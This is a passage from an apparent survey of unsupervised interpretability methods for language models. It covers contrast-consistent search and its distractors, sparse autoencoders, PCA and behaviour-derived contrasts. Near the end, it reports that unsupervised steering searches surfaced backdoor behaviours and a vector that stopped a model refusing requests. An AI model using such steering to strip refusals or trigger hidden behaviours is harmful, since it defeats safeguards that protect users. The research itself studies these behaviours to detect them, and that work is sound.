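In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics, whereas PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. The effect didn't appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B performed the task too poorly to test for it. The wording matters here too, because the prompt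 ended with "Alice says" and a choice. If Alice avoids naming companies, her wrong answer is the true completion of that sentence, so the probes that gave it may have been tracking truth.

The fourth experiment compared three prompts, with no added distraction, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first prompt asked whether an answer was true. The second began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid myths, and the third presented these instructions as given to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose among the prompts.

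### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy for distractions such as the random words. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages, and then normalise the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

In the example above, averaging a pair cancels both truth and the combined feature, because each has opposite signs in the two members. The random word remains, so the clusters are the Banana pairs and the Shed pairs. Within the Banana cluster, the combined feature is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the average leaves 0. Truth still varies after the subtraction, because "positive" is the right answer for only about half of the reviews in each cluster.

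The table shows average accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B. The last three rows use CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, many of them misleading. The prompts for these rows are modelled on those for TruthfulQA.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
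| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, literal instructions | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering helped both methods when the distractor was random words, but it helped only CCS when the distractor was Alice's opinion. Even without clustering, only a few CCS runs on Mistral-7B matched Alice's opinion, so most of the inaccurate runs must have found some other feature. The distractors had more effect on other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the company experiment on any of the three models they tried.

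Clustering did not change the effect of the prompt. The probe trained on labels scored 81% with all three wordings, so the activations encoded the answer about equally well each time. The instructions probably changed how prominent the answer was, which fits the explanation that unsupervised methods find whatever is most prominent. Laurito and colleagues concede that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

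The method also misses any distraction that differs between the two members of a pair, such as the pleasantness of the options in COPA. Pleasantness tends to cancel in the pair average, as truth does, so the clusters can't isolate it.

In more recent and less encouraging tests, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each maths problem, one of them correct, and added that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and normalising within clusters did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. Unusual punctuation in one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model, which a researcher may not know beforehand.

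### Polarity-aware probing

The polarity-aware version of CCS also checks opposing claims against each other. Sadiekh and colleagues compare the probability of a safe claim followed by "Yes" with that of the opposing harmful claim followed by "No", then repeat the comparison with the answer words swapped. Their polar consistency score is half the sum of the two squared differences, made negative if the two answer words favour different claims. A small positive score is good. They combine this score with the contradiction measure described earlier, for which lower is better.

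Sadiekh and colleagues constructed two examples to explain the polar consistency and contradiction scores. In the first, the probe gives the safe claim 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful claim 0.11 and 0.89. Polar consistency is then 0.001 and the contradiction measure is 0.17. In the second, the probe gives the safe claim 0.14 and 0.86, and the harmful claim 0.91 and 0.09, and the scores are 0.003 and 0.20. The scores are almost equally good in both examples, although the claim with the higher "Yes" value is the safe one in the first and the harmful one in the second.

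Consistency scores can reveal that a probe contradicts itself, but a consistent probe may still represent something other than the intended concept. Sadiekh and colleagues argue that the scores reflect knowledge the model encodes, because the scores got worse when they replaced "not" with "ttt". But this control shows only that the probe responds to negation, as would a probe for what is socially acceptable to say.

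### Choosing among a few candidates

In 2022, Collin Burns suggested another reply, that a model may contain only a few truth-like properties, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. A method with stricter consistency requirements could still find any of them.

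The number of candidate concepts may matter less than where they disagree. A few questions with known answers will distinguish a candidate that represents common misconceptions from one that represents the truth. But "what a human expert would say" and "what the model has worked out" could agree on every question that anyone can check and differ only on questions beyond human knowledge, where researchers most want an unsupervised method.

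Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components instead of choosing one, weighting them either by agreement with the rest or by performance on an easier task with labels. This made the results more robust to some distractions, but not reliably. On comments from a news site, every probing method they tried matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

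### What unlabelled data cannot determine

The problem arose before CCS in work on disentanglement, where researchers want a representation in which each number corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as the size or colour of an object in an image. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

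For an example, suppose a program draws images using two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, both with a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors,

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables a and b are also independent and standard normal. A second program could draw a and b at random, convert them back to size and brightness, and produce images with exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only the images can't determine which program made them. If it recovers size and brightness, it has separated the first program's factors but mixed the second's, since changing a alone changes both size and brightness.

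The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. One can mix the factors in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one and the joint distribution stays the same. If the factors aren't normal, one can convert each to a normal factor, rotate as above, and convert back. More data doesn't help, because the old and new factors fit any possible data equally well.

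The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and real data may have more structure. If independent factors combine linearly and aren't normally distributed, a classical method called independent component analysis can recover them, up to order and scale. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their values fill a square. The same rotation turns the square into a diamond. When the rotated coordinate a is near its maximum, b must be near 0, so a and b are no longer independent and the method can rule them out. The method is relevant to concept directions because the linear representation hypothesis also describes an activation as a sum of features. But real concepts are often correlated, and the method assumes independence.

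Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Similarly, CCS runs with a low loss can still differ in what they find, as in the Banana experiment.

### Information that can narrow the choice

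*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists explicit supervision, implicit supervision, and inductive biases (assumptions built into the method) as remedies.

- **Some labels.** A few known answers can eliminate a candidate, provided that the candidates disagree on those questions.
- **Known relations between examples.** Locatello and colleagues mention successive frames of a video. Contrast pairs also belong here, and adding negated statements to them helps to separate truth from polarity.
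- **Several environments.** A researcher can require the direction to work across topics or formats in which the confounds differ, as CARE does.
- **Assumptions about structure.** A method can assume that features add linearly and are independent, or that only a few are present in any one text. The result is then only as good as the assumption.
- **Known effects.** A researcher may know how the concept should change the model's behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise argue that a pattern in the activations can count as a belief only if the model uses it.

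Testing how vectors affect the model's behaviour narrows the choice of concept direction but does not settle it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors can steer a model in the same way. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output scores. If J maps a vector u to zero, adding v + u has the same effect as adding v, to a first approximation. In the earlier example where later layers use only the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) produce the same output.

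One test used steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is weak evidence if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, since the addition would then hardly have changed them. In another test, two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may work, or neither may have had much effect. The algebraic argument holds in either case, so a successful steering test can't identify a unique direction without further assumptions.

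The random words, the match with Alice's opinion and the sentiment in COPA were all real structure in the activations, and the unsupervised methods worked as designed in finding it. But a researcher can't tell from a low loss or a large eigenvalue which structure a method has found, and has to examine the direction afterwards using examples or interventions that distinguish between the likely candidates. Canavan and colleagues warn that when a task has no reliable labels, an unsupervised method can fail without anyone noticing.

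## Decomposing activations without a contrast set

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels, but someone still has to write the pairs and decide how their members differ. Other methods search a model's activations on ordinary text, so nobody has to name a concept first. They instead assume, for example, that concepts account for much of the variation in the activations or that only a few concepts are present at once.

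### Principal components and clusters

The simplest method is PCA on the activations themselves. It ranks directions by variance, which depends on both how common a concept is and how much it changes the activation. If a concept adds a vector of length c to a fraction p of the activations, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)c² along that vector. A grammatical property with c = 3 that is present half the time contributes 2.25, while a topic with c = 10 that is present 1% of the time contributes 0.99. PCA would rank the grammatical property first, although the topic changes an activation more than three times as much.

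Principal components are also perpendicular to each other, but concept directions often aren't. In the earlier example, a network stored "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If the two concepts occur independently, equally often and equally strongly, neither principal component represents a single concept. The first is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two concept directions, and the second is (0.45, −0.89).

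Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions tend to avoid high-variance directions in real models too. In 17 language models, they computed differences in means for 27 concepts, such as verb forms and translations, from pairs of words. They ranked directions by how much the model's output-word vectors vary along them. On average, the top directions that together contained half of a concept direction's squared length accounted for 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random directions. Subtracting one group's average from another's could produce this pattern by cancelling whatever the groups share, but sparse autoencoders gave the same pattern in three models, and linear probes did in two. The probes in a third model were uninformative because most of them detected the concepts no better than chance.

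This evidence applies only indirectly to PCA of activations, because the variance is of the output-word vectors, not the activations. On another measure, the concept directions were less associated with high variance than random directions were in only 13 of the 17 models. The concepts were also all expressible in single words, so the pattern may not hold for concepts such as honesty or planning.

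Some of the variance in activations has little to do with what distinguishes one text from another. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used Gemma-2-9B's activations to match Chinese terms with their English counterparts. They scored each match as 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Subtracting the average activation and removing the first principal component raised the mean score from 0.65 to 0.76. But the same steps made little difference or lowered the score on formal mathematical statements.

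Clustering is limited in a different way because it usually puts each activation in only one group. A text can be in French, about cats and happy at the same time. Covering every combination of ten independent yes-or-no concepts would take 1,024 clusters.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, cluster tokens into groups that can overlap. They run each token in the vocabulary through the model without surrounding text and keep only the sign of each number in its activation. For a seed token such as "France", they find the tokens with the most similar signs, which include Paris, Rome, Spain and Germany. They then cluster these neighbours using the dimensions on which their signs disagree, which separates names for the capital from names of other countries. Repeating this for every seed gave between 81,006 and 682,323 groups per model.

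The signs shared by a group distinguished its tokens from random ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but this test used the same tokens that defined the group. In running text, sign patterns learned from isolated tokens reached an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the model. The method starts from single tokens, so it could easily miss a concept that takes a whole sentence to express.

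Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that individual dimensions carry the concepts, which conflicts with the idea that the residual stream has no preferred axes. The clusters alone aren't enough to establish their conclusion, because activations that point in similar directions have similar signs whichever axes one uses. For example, after a random rotation, two activations at an angle of 60° would still have different signs on about 60/180, or a third, of the dimensions.

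### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is based on the assumption that each activation contains only a few concepts from a long list. Its dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions. About 160 latents were active at a time in its main tests.

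The encoder first computes how active each latent is. For latent i, it takes the dot product of the activation h with a reading vector rᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and applies a threshold function σ:

zᵢ = σ(rᵢ·h + bᵢ).

In the basic version, σ turns negative values into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A version called JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 2 stays at 2. Another version, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0.

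The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activity:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to minimise the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Implementations usually keep each dᵢ at length 1. Otherwise, doubling every dᵢ and halving every zᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

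A dictionary in two dimensions might have three directions 120° apart, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, with no constants and a threshold of 0. The activation (2, 0) has dot products of 2, −1 and −1 with them, so only the first latent switches on and z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which matches the activation exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so z = (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), but the sparsity penalty favours z = (2, 0, 0) because its activities add up to 2 instead of 5.

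PCA could not find these directions. If each one occurred alone, equally often and equally strongly, the activations would have the same variance in every direction in the plane, so the first principal component would be arbitrary.

Latents are never negative, so a concept doesn't need an opposite. Reversing the activation to (−2, 0) turns the first latent off and the other two on, giving z = (0, 1, 1). The decoder then returns (−1, 0), which is half the correct length. The exact answer is z = (0, 2, 2), but the second and third directions partly cancel, which lowers the activation's dot product with each. Real SAEs also make reconstruction errors, partly because the encoder computes each latent from a single dot product.

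The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too short. For the activation (2, 0) with λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z₁ = 1.9. TopK avoids this by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising their size.

The impossibility result for unlabelled data shows that some assumption about structure is necessary. Sparsity is one such assumption, but it can favour the wrong description. Suppose the first two concepts always occur together at strength 2. Their sum is 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (1, √3), which a single latent along (½, √3/2) can reconstruct with an activity of 2. Using a separate latent for each concept would need a total activity of 4, so sparsity favours the single latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

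Each latent has separate vectors for reading and writing because the best vectors for the two can differ, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. In 2025, Alexandros Doumanoglou and colleagues proposed a way to learn such pairs in image networks without labels. They cluster activations by direction to find the reading directions, so the method doesn't depend on reconstructing activations. They call the writing direction "encoding" and the reading direction "decoding", the reverse of SAE usage.

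### How a latent gets a name

After training, the latents are identified only by number. To name one, a researcher collects texts that activate it strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the texts have in common. The researcher then tests whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent. It wrote a short description of the latent, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

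Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a similar test on SAEs with 32,768 latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. The description of one latent that responded to percent signs after numbers scored 0.95.

An overly broad description can still get a high score. Suppose a latent responds only to text about German scientists, but its description is "scientists". All 50 texts that activate the latent fit the description, and perhaps one of the 50 random texts does too, which gives a score of 0.99. Texts about French scientists would reveal the mistake, but a random sample rarely includes any. Random negatives in a contrast set have the same weakness.

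Describing the latents reintroduces human categories, even though training the SAE did not explicitly use them. A describer can only use concepts it can put into words, and the description also depends on which texts the researcher searches. A latent that responds to something people have no phrase for will get a vague description or the name of the nearest familiar concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen match latents with the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active, and predict a tag, such as "baseball", when the share exceeds a threshold. They prefer latents that are active on most posts with the tag and few posts without it. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and leave latents that match no tag unnamed. The tagged and untagged posts amount to a contrast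 set, although the researchers use it to choose among existing directions instead of computing a new one.

### Different dictionary sizes

If latents were the model's own units, a larger dictionary should add missing units and keep the ones already found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

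Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary should improve the reconstruction if the latent represents something the dictionary lacks. Otherwise, the reconstruction counts the same thing twice. In the example above, a second copy of the first latent would turn the reconstruction of (2, 0) into (4, 0). Leask and colleagues found that latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and tended to make it worse when they matched a direction more closely.

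Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no such match in the smaller one, which had 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the squared error was 3.29 for the smaller SAE and 2.52 for the larger one. When it was inactive, the gap was smaller, with errors of 2.70 and 2.23. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information rather than describing it more coarsely.

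Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. To describe any of three shapes in any of three colours, a small dictionary can use six latents and switch on two at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and switch on only one. This is sparser, so the penalty favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote each of these as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick that latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with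 20% by chance.

The parts are meaningful, but they explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The decomposition doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from these parts, since the directions for "Einstein" and "scientist" could overlap for other reasons. A better-supported conclusion is that dictionary size affects which units a researcher sees. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

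### Different random seeds

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, using different random seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the reading vectors and the decoder directions. SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

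Training more SAEs didn't quickly fill the gaps. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.865. Its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, so a researcher who trained only that SAE might never have learned that such a latent could exist.

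Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that an SAE on a small arithmetic model stopped improving in reconstruction after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the share of matching latents between seeds rises with training, and warns that it therefore reflects the training budget as well as the model. But Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on eight billion tokens, so short training is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

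Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most were either stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

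Although the unstable latents differed between seeds, together they covered similar parts of the activation space. The three-direction example shows how this can happen. If activations fill the plane evenly in every direction, rotating all three dictionary directions by 60° gives an equally good dictionary. Training might produce the original directions with one seed and the rotated ones with another. Both sets would span the same plane, but no latent would match across seeds, because no cosine between the two sets would exceed 0.5. For a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the day of the week, the subspace may therefore be a better unit of analysis than the latent.

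### SAEs on random networks

A latent can have a convincing description even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score a description, they marked tokens in a text and asked a language model whether these were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the AUROC was similar for trained and random weights. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the AUROC fell close to chance.

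One explanation, suggested by that control, is that even a random network gives repeated occurrences of a word similar activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "lion", and the description "the word lion" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, the latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. Because a latent for a single word can score as well as one for a broad idea, a description's score needs to be considered together with its content.

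### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues made part of the SAE random and left the language model unchanged. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each example. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

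When some directions were much rarer than others, as some concepts in text are, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, most of them among the most common. This test is severe because, by the k² log m estimate described earlier, reading 20 out of 3,200 concepts with dot products would take thousands of dimensions instead of 100. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that the directions were recoverable there, and that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee finding them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found a gap between reconstruction and latent quality on larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features.

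For real activations, where nobody knows the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions and a trained encoder. In the second, the decoder directions were trained, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random reading vectors and a trained decoder.

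The table shows results for one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is how well the single best latent classifies texts by a property such as sentiment or language. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
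| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed reading vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents in the restricted-decoder version also scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline separately for each measure. The fixed decoder came close to the trained SAEs on probing but did poorly on editing, while the restricted decoder did the reverse. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

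The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random starting point and u is a concept direction perpendicular to r, satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Each latent can therefore align substantially with a concept while staying within its permitted range. Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the largest such cosine to 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64, so this version still stayed fairly close to the trained SAE. They present the result as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict against SAEs.

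Random dictionaries do well partly because they can use different latents for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar check to vectors that summarise satellite data. A dictionary of 1,024 random directions explained 78% of the variance with 16 active at a time, while the first 16 principal components, which are the same for every input, explained 70%. Trained SAEs did better than either at every level of sparsity.

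Trained latents have a much clearer advantage on some tasks. Yang and colleagues matched mathematical statements, table columns and other items across notations by comparing the latents active on each item. They gave more weight to rare latents and ignored those active on every item. A trained dictionary beat a random one of the same size and sparsity on every measure in their main tests. For matching statements in two proof languages, Lean 4 and Metamath, the score was 0.66 with trained latents and 0.15 with random ones. But without the extra weight for rarity, the trained latents scored only 0.10, below the 0.21 for the original activations.

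## Deriving contrasts from the model's own behaviour

A sparse autoencoder can identify thousands of properties of ordinary text, but the researcher must then work out which ones affect the model's behaviour. Other methods start from the behaviour. If a model answers the same request formally one time and chattily the next, the two answers form a contrast, and the researcher doesn't have to choose formality in advance. Researchers can also derive contrasts from the model's decisions on different inputs, or from what changes when they perturb its activations.

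### Sampling many answers to one prompt

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, gave a model a single prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch, and sampled 30 answers with a setting that makes word choice more random. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer's tokens, ran PCA on the 30 averages, and kept the top two components. To name a component, they steered the model in both directions along it and had Llama 3 8B describe the main stylistic difference between the two resulting texts in one word. It chose "Formality" for a pair of project launch messages that began "Hey Team!" and "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

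All 30 answers respond to the same prompt, so PCA removes most of what they have in common when it subtracts the average. The remaining differences may be in style, but they may also be in length or layout.

Eight people checked the labels in two phases, using 20 prompts. In the first phase, before seeing any labels, they listed up to five stylistic controls they wanted for each prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched one of these requests. The labels covered 43.6% of a person's requests on average. The maximum possible was 51.7%, because people made about four requests per prompt and the method supplied only two labels. In the second phase, they read the pairs of steered texts and rated how well the label described the difference. Of the 320 ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5 out of 5.

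The second result is more convincing, because labels could match requests easily in the first phase. A label counted as a match if its text embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a request, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In one run, raising the threshold to 0.85 lowered the share of matching labels from 62.5% to 35%. Generic labels also match easily, because the eight people together made about 31 requests per prompt. PCA on text embeddings of the answers, without the model's activations, gave 38.4%, which suggests that the activations help. Labels from a different prompt would have been a stricter control, because they would show how often a word like "formality" matches regardless of the prompt.

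The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where 35.3% of labels matched. For this model, the top two components mostly reflected structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style may lie in later components, which they did not examine.

Rare behaviours are harder to find, because PCA favours common traits and the sample may not contain a rare one. If a model lies in one answer out of a thousand, a sample of 30 answers has only a 3% chance of containing a lie.

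### Causal differentiating concepts

Answers can vary in ways that don't affect any decision the model makes. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the decisions. In its main example, a model answers whether the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. The probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and low for painters, but for accountants it is higher for men than for women. This gives four groups of biographies: high-income jobs, low-income jobs, and medium-income jobs split by gender. The aim is to recover occupation and gender from the activations and the four groups, without specifying either concept in advance.

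The method compresses each activation into a few numbers z, one for each concept. The first part of the training loss makes z predict the behaviour group c through

p(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z),

where w_c is a learned vector for that group. The second part applies to pairs of groups. For groups k and l, it samples examples from both and, for the best-matching pair, penalises the squared error in

z_l = z_k + δ_kl.

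Each learned δ_kl may have only one nonzero entry, so moving from one group to the other changes a single concept. Together, the δ's must cover every entry of z.

Prediction alone could not separate the two concepts. Rotating z and every w_c by 45° leaves each w_c · z unchanged, so the rotated numbers predict behaviour equally well but mix gender with occupation. The second part of the loss rules out this rotation. If changing an accountant's gender changes z by (2, 0), the same change after the rotation is (1.41, 1.41), which has two nonzero entries instead of one.

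Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale, under two assumptions. The first is that behaviour depends on the concepts through the formula above. The second is that, for every concept, there is a pair of groups that this concept alone distinguishes. This means that replacing its value in an example from one group with its value in an example from the other sometimes changes the behaviour to that of the other group, while replacing any other single concept never does. The second assumption fails for a concept that affects behaviour only when another concept changes with it. Nobody knows a real model's concepts beforehand, so nobody can check this assumption directly.

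Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on real biographies with simulated decisions, computed from gender and income level so that the right answer was known. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 when each learned number captures at most one concept. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the full method scored 0.86, while a baseline without the comparison between groups scored 0.05. Sparse autoencoder latents scored at most 0.76, even when the best latent for each concept was chosen using the right answers. These results show that the method can recover concepts from activations, but not that Llama uses those concepts, because the decisions weren't Llama's.

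A second experiment used Llama's real refusals. The prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but alarming-looking. Goyal and colleagues sorted them into three groups by the model's probability of refusing, and set the number of concepts to two. The three kinds of prompt separated along the two concept axes, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic, even though the method used no labels for the kinds of prompt. But they had chosen the prompts, the phrases that counted as a refusal, the number of groups and the number of concepts. They also did not shift activations along either axis to see whether refusals changed, so the claim that these concepts cause refusal depends on the two assumptions.

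### Searching for perturbations with large effects

Disturbing the activations is a more direct way to find out what changes behaviour. In 2024, Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner introduced unsupervised steering vectors, which a researcher finds by adding a vector v at an early layer and adjusting it until a later layer changes as much as possible. If F(h) is the later activation that results from an early activation h, the search in its simplest form maximises the average of

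‖F(h + v) − F(h)‖², with ‖v‖ = R.

Without the fixed length R, the search could increase the change in output by making v longer. But R also affects which direction the search finds. Suppose h = (0, 0) and F(h) = (h₁, max(0, 3h₂ − 6)). With R = 1, the best vector is (1, 0), because a push of length 1 along the second axis has no effect. With R = 4, pushing along the first axis changes the output by 4 and pushing along the second changes it by 6, so the best vector is (0, 4).

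The researcher repeats the search to get many vectors, then reads the steered outputs to see what each one does. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that the 2024 experiments uncovered step-by-step reasoning and backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off. It also notes that the search isn't guaranteed to find a particular behaviour. Mack and Turner had to search through 32 trained vectors to find one that stopped a model from refusing requests.

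A steering vector makes the same change to every activation, but some behaviours may need a change that depends on the input. A low-rank adapter can do this by adding a small correction BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. With rank 2, the matrix A reduces x to two numbers and B turns them into the correction. Mallavarapu and Gu describe 2026 work in which Mack, Nina Panickssery and Turner train such adapters without a target behaviour, to bring out interpretable behavioural modes.

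*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* reports a similar experiment on Qwen1.5-14B, with 20 training runs and a rank-2 adapter at each of the model's 48 layers. The loss rewarded next-word probabilities that differed from the original model's. This reward alone produced gibberish, because the adapted model could differ from the original by spreading its probability over many words. The experimenter therefore added a penalty of −log q(w), where w is a word sampled from the adapted model's probabilities q. The average penalty is the entropy of q, which is 6.9 for an even spread over 1,000 words and 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two.

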